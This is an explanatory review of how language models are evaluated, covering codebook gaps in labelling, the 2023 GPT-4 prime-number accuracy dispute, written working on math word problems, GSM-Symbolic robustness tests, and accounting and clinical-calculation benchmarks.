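Following the codebook perfectly doesn't help if the codebook omits something important. In *What is a protest anyway?*, Halterman and Keith (2025) compare four real definitions of a protest. One requires at least three participants and excludes violence by protesters, while another has no minimum and includes violence. The correct label for "a group of angry youth smashed the windows of businesses" therefore depends on the project. Human coders tend to ask about such cases, which forces researchers to decide. A model given only the word "protest" returns a plausible label without indicating that the definition is unclear.

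This can reverse a study's conclusion. Suppose that peaceful protests raise the vote against a government by 2 points and violent ones lower it by 10. A researcher wants to measure the effect of peaceful protests, but the codebook doesn't mention violence, and a quarter of the events labelled as protests are violent. The average effect is then

$$0.75 \times 2 - 0.25 \times 10 = -1$$

and protests appear to help the government.

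Halterman and Keith simulated a similar situation with 10,000 documents, using a statistical method that corrects a model's labelling errors with 1,000 human labels. With a complete codebook, the method gave the right answer on average, and a more accurate model made the estimates more precise. With a codebook that did not cover violence, the estimates were wrong however accurate the model was, because the human labels left out violence too. The simulation assumes that violent and peaceful protests have opposite effects, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

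The argument also assumes that a complete codebook gives every text one correct label. Nakamura and colleagues doubt this and think some ambiguity will remain however carefully researchers write the rules. Halterman and Keith suggest testing completeness by checking whether two experts who work independently and use only the codebook agree almost perfectly. The three students came close to that level of agreement on only one of the 14 codebooks in the main comparison, the one for negative campaigning.

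### Sorting mismatches by cause

Tai and Li developed an audit to find out why a model's labels differ from the gold labels. They first look for categories with unusually low F1 scores or a large gap between precision and recall, then check which other categories the model confuses them with. For each common confusion, they read five to ten of the texts alongside the codebook and decide on a cause:

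| Cause | How to recognise it |
|---|---|
| Model error | The written rules clearly support the gold label |
| Codebook defect | The rules are incomplete, unclear or contradictory, and rewording can fix them |
| Gold-label problem | The rules support the model's label, or similar texts have different gold labels |
| Open question | Researchers would have to add a new rule to decide the case |

Tai and Li rewrite the codebook only to fix defects in it, then test the new version on new texts. This guards against changing the rules just to raise the score.

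In the Pakistani data, Llama-3.3-70B labelled 30% of the "other" cases as assassinations. The codebook defined an assassination as an attempt to kill a specific person, but its definition also covered any discovery of a body with bullet wounds. Tai and Li limited this rule to victims the killers had deliberately singled out and wrote a clearer definition of "other". On 1,045 new reports, the F1 score for "other" rose from 0.43 to 0.54 and that for riots from 0.73 to 0.77, while the average over all 12 categories hardly changed.

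They found a contradiction in the codebook on European summits too. One rule treated statements that Europe "must" or "should" do something as merely descriptive, but other guidance allowed politicians to claim credit for future actions. Resolving this raised Llama's macro-F1 from 0.65 to 0.68 on new texts but did not produce the same gains with Google's Gemma. A further rewrite, based on Gemma's errors, helped Gemma with the category it targeted but lowered Llama's macro-F1 by 0.035. If the rewrite had only made the rule clearer, it should have helped both models. Testing the new wording on human coders would be a better check, but Tai and Li did not do this.

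Tai and Li illustrate a gold-label problem with six short reports about security forces destroying the houses or hideouts of suspected militants. In the gold labels, three are attacks on civilians and three are attacks on combatants. Llama labeled all six "combatants", so three of its answers counted as errors. Tai and Li consider the reports nearly identical and the gold labels inconsistent.

However, the three "combatants" reports all describe attacks by helicopters or jets, while the three "civilians" reports describe police or other security forces demolishing buildings, apparently on the ground, so the annotators may have been following an unwritten rule. On the audit's development sample, a small model that Halterman and Keith had fine-tuned on other reports from the same dataset scored 0.81 for attacks on civilians, while Llama with the original codebook scored 0.60. Training could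 hardly have helped this much if the labels in that category were mostly arbitrary.

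## GPT-4 and the prime numbers

Whether 17,077 is a prime number is a yes/no question, like many that coders answered about speeches and tweets, but answering it correctly requires a calculation. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (July 2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported that GPT-4's accuracy on such questions had fallen from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Much of the drop came from the choice of test numbers, and most of the rest from a change in how GPT-4 responded to one instruction. At the time, however, the result seemed to confirm many users' suspicion that OpenAI had degraded the model to save computing costs.

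### Testing 17,077 by hand

A prime is a whole number above 1 that is not the product of two smaller ones. *Lectures notes on number theory for computer science* (2026) shows that factors come in pairs, since if *a* is a factor of *n*, so is *n*/*a*. The two can't both be larger than the square root of *n*, because their product would be larger than *n*. Anyone looking for a factor of 17,077 can therefore stop at its square root, about 130.7. They can also skip 4, 6 and every other composite (non-prime) number, because any number divisible by a composite is also divisible by a smaller prime. That leaves 31 primes to try, from 2 to 127.

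Three of them are quick. The last digit rules out 2 and 5, and the digits add up to 22, which is not a multiple of 3. The other 28 take a division each:

$$\begin{aligned}17{,}077 &= 7 \times 2{,}439 + 4\\ 17{,}077 &= 11 \times 1{,}552 + 5\\ &\;\;\vdots\\ 17{,}077 &= 127 \times 134 + 59\end{aligned}$$

The number 17,077 is prime because dividing it by any smaller number greater than 1 leaves a remainder. Showing that a number is composite usually takes much less work, because one factor is enough. For example, 16,450 ends in 0, so it is divisible by 10, and the digits of 4,323 add up to 12, so it is divisible by 3.

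### Five hundred questions with the same answer

Chen and colleagues compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which OpenAI still offered to programmers. They asked the models questions such as "Is 17077 a prime number?" and told them to think step by step and then answer "[Yes]" or "[No]". They set the temperature to 0.1 to limit random variation. In the first version of the paper, which contains the 97.6% and 2.4% figures, GPT-3.5 did much better in June than in March, while GPT-4 did worse.

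In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Zhang, Press and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime. They used only primes because they wanted to see how a model justifies a wrong answer, and a model that calls a prime composite tends to invent factors, which are easy to check. GPT-4 gave the wrong answer for 374 of the 500. For example, it gave 9,677 as 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685. When asked about the invented factors in a new conversation, it identified the error in 346 of the 374 cases. GPT-4 could often do the division that would have exposed its mistake, but it had not done it before answering.

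An all-prime set is a poor way to find out whether a model can tell primes from composites, as Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, soon pointed out. Imagine two programs that ignore the number and always give the same answer:

| | 500 primes | 500 primes and 500 composites |
|---|---|---|
| Always "prime" | 100% | 50% |
| Always "not prime" | 0% | 50% |

Neither program can do any mathematics, but replacing the first with the second would look like a total collapse on the first test and leave the score on the other unchanged.

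Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, tested the models on 500 composites from the same range. Each was the product of two primes, neither below 30, so the last digit could not show that the number was composite. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. GPT-3.5 switched the other way. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that "all four models are equally awful" and that each was mostly guessing, with a different default. GPT-3 had a similar bias toward one label when classifying film reviews, but in the prime tests the bias reversed when the model was updated.

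They also looked at the written working. For 19,997, the March version of GPT-4 correctly wrote that it had to try the primes up to 139, listed them, and stated that none of them divided the number, without showing any divisions. The answer was right, but a model that always ended such a list with "prime" would have done just as well on this test.

### The test with composite numbers

Chen and colleagues then revised the paper and added 500 composites, drawn at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000. They also tried a prompt that asked for just "[Yes]" or "[No]", without the instruction to think step by step:

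| | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, step by step | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4, direct answer | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| GPT-3.5, step by step | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5, direct answer | 50.5% | 60.4% |

GPT-4 still lost 33 points with the original prompt, so the all-prime test did not account for the whole decline. The June model correctly classified 499 of the 500 composites but only 12 of the 500 primes. Its macro-F1 works out to about 0.36, barely above the 0.33 that a program would score by always answering "not prime".

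The March score of 84% is less impressive than it looks, because a program that checks only the last digit would score about the same. About two-thirds of the composites in this range end in 5 or an even digit, so a program that calls every other number prime would get all 500 primes and about 337 of the composites right. If GPT-4 did as well on the primes as in the first version of the paper, it got 488 primes and 352 composites right, which is nearly the same result. This also explains how the March model could do well here and very badly in Narayanan and Kapoor's test, where every composite was hard.

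Chen and colleagues partly defend the model's working. They read the March model's answers for eight numbers and found the logic mostly sound, with the correct conclusion in seven. In a second attempt at 19,997, the model went through the primes one at a time, but it wrongly said that 4,323 leaves a remainder when divided by 3. Eight answers are too few to show how often GPT-4 really calculated, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that it is unclear where pretending to do the test ends and doing it begins. A model that writes "not divisible by 37" without giving the remainder may or may not have done the division.

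The clear change by June was that GPT-4's replies to the step-by-step prompt had shrunk from an average of 638 characters to 4, just enough for "[No]". It had stopped writing out its working even when the prompt asked for it, so it had to answer before doing any of the divisions. Narayanan and Kapoor saw the same thing when they repeated the test.

GPT-3.5 had a different problem. In March it tended to write "[No]" before going through the steps, and sometimes then concluded correctly that the number was prime. Chen and colleagues counted the first answer, so they marked these replies wrong. By June it usually reasoned first, so part of its improvement may come from where it put the answer. Zhang and colleagues had found that GPT-3.5 got only 2 of the same 500 primes wrong when they added "Let's think step by step" and read the replies by hand. Since every number was prime, that result can't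 show how well it recognised composites.

### Ability and behaviour

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability (what it can do with a suitable prompt) from its behaviour (what it does with a particular prompt). Models acquire most of their abilities in the expensive first stage of training, which developers don't repeat every few months. Later fine-tuning is much cheaper and can easily change how long a model's answers are or which answer it tends to give in uncertain cases. A change between March and June is therefore more likely to be a change in behaviour than in capability.

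This is a sensible argument, but it doesn't prove that GPT-4 had kept all its abilities. A second task in the revised paper gives better evidence. A number is "happy" if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 gives 1 + 0 = 1. Chen and colleagues asked how many happy numbers there were in each of 500 short intervals, so no single default answer could score close to 100%.

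With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June, and its average reply shrank from about 2,160 characters to 10. The June model mostly answered "1", which was correct for about a third of the intervals. With the direct prompt, accuracy rose slightly, from 27.0% to 32.0%. Accuracy fell sharply only where the March model had written out its working and the June model had not, which fits a change in behaviour much better than a general loss of mathematical ability.

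The paper's programming test had a similar problem. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran as submitted fell from about half to 10%, mainly because the June model put formatting marks around its code. After Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 70% of the June model's programs were correct, up from 52% for the earlier version.

In a talk in October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor presented the episode as a lesson in prompt sensitivity and construct validity (whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure). The first version of the prime test had problems with both. A better test would include composites without small factors, report results for primes and composites separately, and try more than one prompt.

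The criticism did not refute Chen and colleagues' main claim that the "same" service can change substantially within months. Such changes can break a company's software, and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that they make it hard to build reliable products. OpenAI offered fixed versions of its models, but at the time it kept them available for only a few months. The software developer Simon Willison doubted that GPT-4 was getting worse, but complained that "the lack of release notes and transparency may be the biggest story here" (Willison (2023), in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren’t convinced*).

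### Primes after GPT-4

Chatbots still made mistakes about primes at the start of 2025. Rahman (2025), in *Large Language Models in Numberland*, gave five of them 25 numbers with up to 54 digits, three times each. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did best. Large primes caused the most errors, except for famous ones of the form 2^*p* − 1, which the chatbots recognised whatever their size. But they often mistook composites of the same form, such as 2^27 − 1, for primes. A brief attempt at division would have shown that this number is divisible by 7, so the chatbots seem to have relied on what it looked like.

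*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) found a more direct sign of this in an open model. When asked about the prime 10,463, the model answered that it was 103 × 101, which actually equals 10,403. The paper traced the false factors to the combination of "104", "63" and "prime" in the prompt. The model again gave 103 as a factor when the same pieces appeared in a nonsensical line about a "prime telephone number" ending in 10463.

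Later reasoning models did much better. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) gave six models 100 maths questions, 34 of them yes/no. The paper prints only one batch of 25, in which seven of the ten yes/no questions are about primes, some with eight digits. Testing a prime of that size by hand would take about a thousand divisions.

| Model | Yes/no questions | Questions with a number as the answer |
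|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 91.2% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 98.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.3% | 92.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 44.1% | 34.8% |

The older Claude 3 Haiku did no better than chance on the yes/no questions. The three reasoning models were clearly not guessing, but they did worse on these questions than on the others, even though a guess is much more likely to be right when there are only two options. With 34 questions, the gap amounts to a few mistakes. Todasco used the companies' chat websites for most of the models and does not report whether any of them ran code, so the scores may not reflect unaided calculation.

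Extra training does not seem to produce a shortcut for the related problem of factoring numbers. *Semiprime Factorization with Discrete Diffusion and Beam Search* (November 2026) trained networks specifically to factor products of two primes. The networks did well on small numbers, including ones not seen in training. But each additional binary digit required far more data, and the networks improved roughly as if they had learned to search by brute force.

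A model that can run code doesn't need any of this, since a few lines of Python can test an eight-digit number almost instantly. But it has to use the tool, and a prompt can interfere with that too. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave open models a mixture of tasks, including calculations too large to do reliably without a tool. When they told Meta's Llama-3.3-70B to consider first whether it needed a tool, its accuracy over all the tasks fell from 83.1% to 47.9%. The model wrote that it was going to call a tool but never produced a valid call. As with GPT-4 in June 2023, the low score did not mean that the model lacked the ability.

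A correct answer can be just as hard to interpret. One problem in *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) was to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. The model estimated the sixth root of the product, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied candidates until one set matched. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* counts this as a shortcut because the problem was meant to test a number-theoretic derivation. The method is still reasonable, and unlike the March 2023 answer for 19,997, it ended with a multiplication that checked the result.

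## Word problems with and without written working

*An Independent Evaluation of ChatGPT on Mathematical Word Problems (MWP)* (Shakarian, Koyyalamudi et al., 2023) found that ChatGPT failed on 84% of school algebra problems when it had to reply with only the final numbers, but on 20% when it could write out its steps. The effect was even larger than one found later that year, when GPT-4 lost more than half its accuracy on happy numbers if it didn't write out its working.

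### A thousand algebra problems

The test used DRAW-1K, a collection of 1,000 word problems on topics such as ages, prices and mixtures, with the equations that solve them. The Arizona State University group gave ChatGPT the whole collection three times. In January and mid-February, it told ChatGPT to give only the numbers, with "absolutely no other text". For the last run, also in February, it dropped this instruction, so ChatGPT could show its working.

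| Reply | January, numbers only | February, numbers only | February, with working |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers correct | 135 | 134 | 513 |
| Some answers correct | 25 | 26 | 287 |
| No answer correct | 831 | 830 | 186 |
| "No solution" | 9 | 10 | 14 |

The failure rates of 84% and 20% count only the last two rows. This is generous to ChatGPT, because someone who needs two numbers and gets one right has not solved the problem. If only complete answers count, ChatGPT scored 13% without written working and 51% with it, still below the 59% reported for a system built for word problems. The effect of the working is very large under either scoring method.

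Between the first two runs, OpenAI announced an update that improved ChatGPT's mathematics, but it made no visible difference to the direct answers. The group also reworded its instruction between those runs, so the poor results don't depend on one wording.

ChatGPT's failure rate rose almost linearly with the number of additions and subtractions in a problem. R², which measures how closely data fit a line and is 1 for a perfect fit, was 0.82 and 0.87 in the runs without working and 0.92 in the run with it. When ChatGPT showed its working, failures also rose steadily with the number of multiplications and divisions, but problems with more unknowns no longer gave it extra trouble. Perhaps the working helped it keep track of several quantities, while each additional operation was still another chance to make a mistake.

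### One problem, both ways

One of the problems goes like this. A whole number is three times another, and adding 20 to the smaller one gives 6 more than the larger. If the larger number is $x$ and the smaller is $y$, the written solution is:

$$\begin{aligned}x &= 3y\\ y + 20 &= x + 6\\ y + 20 &= 3y + 6\\ 14 &= 2y\\ y &= 7, \quad x = 21\end{aligned}$$

Each line requires one small change to the lines above it. If a model writes out the solution this way, "14 = 2*y*" is already in its text, and the model only has to halve 14.

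To answer "21" directly, the model must turn the story into equations, combine them, solve for $y$ and multiply by 3, all without writing anything down. The network has a fixed number of layers and passes through them once for each new token, so it can do only a limited number of steps that depend on one another before the first token of the answer. Each token of working adds another pass, and the text stores the result. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) summarises theoretical research that supports this explanation. The research suggests that networks of this type cannot solve some kinds of problems on their own, but that written working can compensate by serving as extra memory.

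Mistakes in the working also become part of the text the model uses to generate later steps. Shakarian and colleagues print a reply to this problem in which ChatGPT set up and simplified the equations correctly, then made an error in the line that should have read 2*y* = 14. Its final answers were 42 and 14, both twice the correct values. Substituting them into the story would have exposed the error, since 14 + 20 is 34 and 42 + 6 is 48. The written working does let a reader find the faulty line, which the answers alone would not.

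### From worked examples to a habit

Wei and colleagues had found this effect a year earlier, in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). They put eight solved problems in the prompt, with the steps of each solution written out. On GSM8K, a collection of primary-school maths problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM from 18% to 57%. Adding a calculator improved accuracy very little, which suggests that most of the remaining mistakes were not in the arithmetic.

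*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) then showed that the examples were not essential. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised a GPT-3 model's accuracy on a set of easier problems from 17.7% to 78.7%. ChatGPT often wrote out its steps without being asked, so Shakarian and colleagues had to tell it not to.

Written working did not make ChatGPT good at harder mathematics. For *Mathematical Capabilities of ChatGPT*, Frieder, Pinchetti and colleagues (2023) collected 709 prompts, from school algebra to graduate textbooks and olympiad problems, and personally graded the full replies from 1 to 5. They set the pass mark at 3.5, halfway between a 5 and the 2 they gave to replies that showed an understanding of the question but got it wrong. Two versions of ChatGPT from January 2023 averaged 3.20 and 3.29. GPT-4 averaged 4.15 on a smaller selection of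 170 prompts, but still failed the olympiad problems and one of the graduate chapters.

ChatGPT was asked in one case to prove that if two sets are compact, so is the set of all sums of a point from one and a point from the other. For sets in the plane, compact means closed and of limited extent. ChatGPT said the statement was false and gave two line segments as a counterexample. It correctly worked out that their sum is a filled square, then wrongly said that a square is not compact. Writing out the calculation could not supply this missing fact. ChatGPT and GPT-4 almost never expressed doubt, even when they were completely wrong.

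### New names, new numbers

Correct working might still be an imitation of solutions in the training text. Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, tested this by turning 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filling each with new names and numbers in 50 different ways. In other versions they added further conditions to the problem, or a clause that sounds relevant but changes nothing. They tested 25 models, with eight worked examples in every prompt. These are the accuracies of four of them:

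| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two more conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9B (chat version) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

In the best-known example of an irrelevant clause, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Most models did little better even when the prompt contained eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause.

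Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models match a problem to similar solutions in their training data rather than reasoning formally. But the three kinds of test they ran provide very different evidence.

The test with new names and numbers provides the weakest evidence. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, point out that each original score comes from only 100 problems. Gemma2-9B solved 87 of them, which is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 79% to 92%, so its drop to 79.1% on the new versions could just about be chance. They found that three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions, one did significantly better, and the other 21 showed no significant difference. Two of these four significant results are doubtful because of what looks like a copying error in the Apple paper. For both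 Gemma-7B and Llama3-8B, the paper lists identical scores on the new problems for the base and chat versions, although the two versions differ by 13 points or more on the originals.

Looking at several models together, Ivanova and colleagues did find weak evidence of a general drop. But the new problems also had larger numbers. In one of them, a total of 62 toys became a number between 100 and 500. The problem takes three additions or subtractions, and the chance of getting all three right is the product of the chances for each. For Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, they estimated this as

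$$0.949 \times 0.941 \times 0.920 \approx 0.82$$

With numbers closer to the originals, it would be about 0.87. This 4.5-point difference is not far from the model's total drop of 5.9 points on the new versions, so arithmetic errors could explain much of that drop, though this estimate comes from a single template.

Mirzadeh and colleagues concede in a later version of their paper that their results are not significant under these assumptions. Their own test, which gave significant results for most models, treats the score on the 100 original problems as exact. That is hard to defend because another 100 problems would have given a different score.

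In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the open models and compared results on each problem with results on its own variants. Eight models did significantly worse on the variants. The researchers confirmed that the variants used larger numbers, and after they allowed for this, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight. Phi-2 had no significant drop when it wrote a short program to do the arithmetic. For two others, Gemma2-9B and Mathstral-7B, the researchers found no better explanation than patterns learned from the training text. The pattern-matching theory therefore seems right for some small models, but it is not a general result about language models.

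The test with more conditions doesn't separate reasoning from arithmetic either. More conditions usually mean more calculations, so a model with a fixed error rate per calculation will do worse on longer problems even if it always chooses the right operations. The score of o1-preview barely changed.

### When is a clause irrelevant?

The irrelevant clauses are a much bigger problem. Ivanova and colleagues found a significant drop for all 25 models, and GPT-4o's fall from 95% to 63% is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

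*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) offers another explanation, that many of the clauses are ambiguous. Apple had not released its problems, so the 2026 test used new clauses written by Claude Opus 4.6. On all 945 usable problems, the drops were about as large as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then kept only the 117 problems whose clauses it judged irrelevant. It rejected, for example, a remark that three of a basketball player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers", which may well change the score. On the 117 problems, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of the losses was statistically significant.

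GPT-4o matters most because it was also in the original study. The 2026 test used the August 2024 version, so later progress in AI cannot explain its small loss. The difference must come from the choice of clauses. But the check may have favored the models. A clause that misleads one language model may also seem relevant to another, so GPT-5.5 could have removed some of the problems that models get wrong. A second, less strict check by Claude Opus kept about a third of the problems, and there was still no significant drop on these, though Claude had also written the clauses.

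*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* also argues that leaving out fruit described as unusually small is reasonable, since the questioner must have mentioned the size for some reason. This is hard to accept for Oliver's kiwis, because the question asks how many he has, and small kiwis still count. Some of the original errors were surely real, but the size of the drop is hard to interpret without knowing how many of Apple's clauses were as clear as this one.

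Another test on the same 100 problems points to improvement in the stronger models. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) changed the problems in seven ways, each at several strengths. Of the models tested, only GPT-4o-mini collapsed when the problems contained distracting information.

### Reasoning models and research physics

As of 2026, users rarely need to ask for written working on a hard problem, because developers train reasoning models to produce it. In results for the benchmark *Physics* (2025), updated to include models from 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 90.4% on 602 university problems and the much smaller open model Qwen3.8-27B scored 88.5%. All the listed models reasoned before answering, so the scores don't show how much the working contributed.

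For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) went well beyond university exercises and asked physicists for 50 unpublished research calculations, each with a definite answer that was hard to guess. A world expert in the right specialty would typically need about a day or less to solve one. GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right, at an average cost of less than $3 each. Chandra and colleagues first marked several more of its answers wrong, but the errors turned out to be in the human solutions.

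Many of these problems resemble the Apple test at a much higher level. The physicists often took a calculation from a recent paper and changed it so that the old answer no longer applied. One problem moved a calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open model GLM 5.3 found the paper and used its five-dimensional formulas anyway, much as a weaker model in 2024 might have missed a changed detail in a familiar problem. Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 46 problems, made a similar mistake on another one when it took its starting values from a published paper instead of the question. GPT-6 Astra solved both problems. It failed only the problem of finding the equation behind a given curve, which no model solved.

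The models produced these results using written working combined with web search and programs they wrote and ran themselves. Without web search, GPT-6 Astra solved 46 of the 50 problems, but it could still run programs, and many of the problems require numerical work that nobody would do by hand. Each model had only one attempt at each problem, so small differences between the scores may be due to chance.

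Writing more did not guarantee better answers. GPT-6 Astra produced about 18,000 tokens per problem, including its programs. The open model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash produced about 460,000 per problem and solved 27 problems. Extra tokens let a model take more steps, but it still has to choose the right ones and carry them out correctly.

### Does working help with labels?

Written working usually improves classification performance by only a few percentage points, as the 2026 survey by Scherp and colleagues noted. On the algebra problems, it nearly quadrupled the share of complete solutions.

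The explanation for the algebra result also accounts for this difference. Solving for $x$ produces intermediate results that the next step needs, and a model that cannot write them down has to hold them all at once. A model rarely needs such intermediate results to recognise that a review is negative, and it cannot work out the annotators' unwritten rules by reasoning about the text.

Written working should help more when the label depends on several steps, for example when a coder following a codebook must count the participants in a protest, check for violence and then apply an exception. Deciding whether a number is prime is an extreme case, since a single yes or no can depend on dozens of divisions.

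## Accounting exams and clinical formulas

Accounting and medical problems often require a rule that the question leaves out, such as the formula for estimating kidney function, whereas school algebra problems usually include everything needed to solve them. Solving these professional problems means knowing the rule, finding the right figures and doing the calculation, and tests can show which step goes wrong. When GPT-4 had to apply medical formulas in 2024, it used the wrong formula more often than it got the arithmetic wrong.

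### ChatGPT's accounting grades

In December 2022 and January 2023, accounting teachers at 186 institutions in 14 countries typed their own exam questions into ChatGPT and graded the replies. More than 300 of them published the results in *The ChatGPT Artificial Intelligence Chatbot* (Wood, Achhpilia and colleagues, 2023). They used 25,817 questions from 869 exams and other assessments, plus 2,268 from textbook question banks. Students averaged 76.7% on the assessments, while ChatGPT scored 47.5% if only fully correct answers counted and 56.5% if partly correct answers earned half the points. Even with partial credit, ChatGPT beat the student average on only 15.8% of the assessments.

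ChatGPT got no points for 636 questions that it could not attempt, such as those with images. These were only 2.5% of the total, far too few to explain a 20-point gap.

Its results depended heavily on the type of question:

| Question type | Questions | Fully correct | Partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| True/false and similar | 792 | 68.7% | 4.5% |
| Multiple choice | 20,084 | 59.5% | 4.2% |
| Short answer | 1,988 | 39.1% | 37.1% |
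| Workout problems | 1,301 | 28.7% | 40.6% |

Guessing inflates the true/false and multiple-choice scores. If ChatGPT could answer some questions and guessed the rest at random, it could answer about 37% of the true/false questions and, with four options per question, 46% of the multiple-choice questions. It often solved workout problems partially. The teachers noticed that it sometimes added two numbers when it should have subtracted them, or divided incorrectly.

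On the textbook questions, ChatGPT got 83.1% right in auditing and 76.8% in accounting information systems, but 61.7% in financial accounting, 56.6% in tax and 55.5% in managerial accounting. Wood and colleagues suggest that it did better in the first two topics because they involve less mathematics. This is plausible, but they did not record which questions needed a calculation, and tax questions also depend on many detailed rules.

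### A better model, solved examples and a calculator

GPT-3.5 also did badly on the American exam for certified public accountants (CPAs). It scored between 35% and 48% on the four sections in a trial by the magazine *Accounting Today*, according to the accountants' association NYSSCPA. A group of researchers then tested how much a newer model and various aids would help. They used practice questions for the CPA exam and three other certificates, for management accountants, internal auditors and tax agents. These are the average scores over all the exams:

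| System | Average score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 53.1% | |
| GPT-4 | 69.6% | 16.5 |
| GPT-4 with ten solved examples | 76.2% | 6.6 |
| The same, with written reasoning, a calculator and web search | 85.1% | 8.9 |

GPT-3.5 passed none of the 12 exam sections, GPT-4 on its own passed five, and the final system passed all 12. On the CPA exam, the final system still scored higher in auditing (91.5%) than in financial accounting (78%), according to early figures that NYSSCPA reported.

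The last step added three things at once, so the 8.9 points do not measure the effect of a calculator alone. On CPA questions, this step helped much more when the model had to apply a rule than when it only had to remember one. A calculator could explain that difference, but so could written reasoning. The exams were also easier than the real ones in one respect, because the researchers used only multiple-choice questions without images and left out workout problems, the type on which ChatGPT had done worst.

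### Labels and sums in finance

Few studies have tested the same models on both classification and calculation. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) did so with eight financial datasets. The scores below are for prompts with solved examples, except in the last row, where the models wrote out their working. The first two rows show F1 weighted by class size, the third shows macro-F1, and the last shows accuracy.

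| Task | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news and posts | 78.3 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| What a headline reports about the gold price | 74.8 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| How two people, companies or other entities are related | 29.5 | 46.9 | 56.3 |
| Calculations from company reports | 63.9 | 78.0 | 68.9 |

GPT-4 did about as well as the small trained model on sentiment, much worse on headlines and relations, and much better on calculations, so its disadvantage was mainly in labeling text. Training on examples seems to help less with long calculations. On questions that needed more than two steps, the trained model was right only 22.8% of the time, compared with 32.1% for ChatGPT. Human experts got 91.2% of all the calculation questions right, so GPT-4 was still far from professional standards.

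Having the models write out their working raised ChatGPT's accuracy on the calculations from 48.6% to 63.9% and GPT-4's from 68.8% to 78.0%, but it did not prevent every error. In a related test, ChatGPT found the right three amounts, $753 million, $785 million and $1,134 million, but added them up to $3,672 million instead of $2,672 million.

### From a patient note to a number

Doctors use online calculators for many routine formulas and scores. *MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) is a test of 1,047 questions based on 55 of these calculators. Thirty-six of the calculators use an equation, and the other 19 add up points, as in a heart-risk score that gives two points to patients over 65.

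To write the questions, the researchers had GPT-3.5 search 180,000 public patient notes for cases that suited each calculator. GPT-4 extracted the values from these notes, and medical professionals checked and corrected them. A program then calculated each answer and wrote out the steps. The search found no suitable notes for 21 calculators, so clinicians wrote notes for them or the researchers generated notes from templates.

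One note from the accompanying training data describes a 78-year-old man with a badly enlarged aorta. The question asks for his glomerular filtration rate (GFR), a measure of how fast the kidneys filter blood, using a formula called the MDRD equation:

$$\text{GFR} = 175 \times \text{creatinine}^{-1.154} \times \text{age}^{-0.203} \times c_{\text{sex}} \times c_{\text{race}}$$

The note is full of other numbers, such as catheter sizes and amounts of contrast dye. The only ones that matter are his age and his creatinine, a waste product in the blood, which is 1.8 mg/dL. The coefficient for sex is 1 for men. The note does not state his race, in which case the benchmark also sets that coefficient to 1. This gives

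$$175 \times 1.8^{-1.154} \times 78^{-0.203} \approx 175 \times 0.5075 \times 0.4130 \approx 36.7$$

The benchmark accepts answers within 5% for a formula like this one, so any answer from about 34.8 to 38.5 would count as correct. Point scores and dates have to match exactly.

### Wrong formula, wrong value or wrong arithmetic

GPT-4 scored 20.8% when it had to answer directly and 37.9% when it wrote out its working. With a solved example for the same calculator in the prompt as well, it reached 50.9%, the best result of the eight models tested. Khandekar and colleagues sorted its wrong answers by the first mistake in each. These are shares of all the questions:

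| First mistake | Written working | Written working and a solved example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong formula or rule | 35% | 20% |
| Wrong value from the note | 19% | 13% |
| Wrong arithmetic | 8% | 16% |
| All wrong answers | 62% | 49% |

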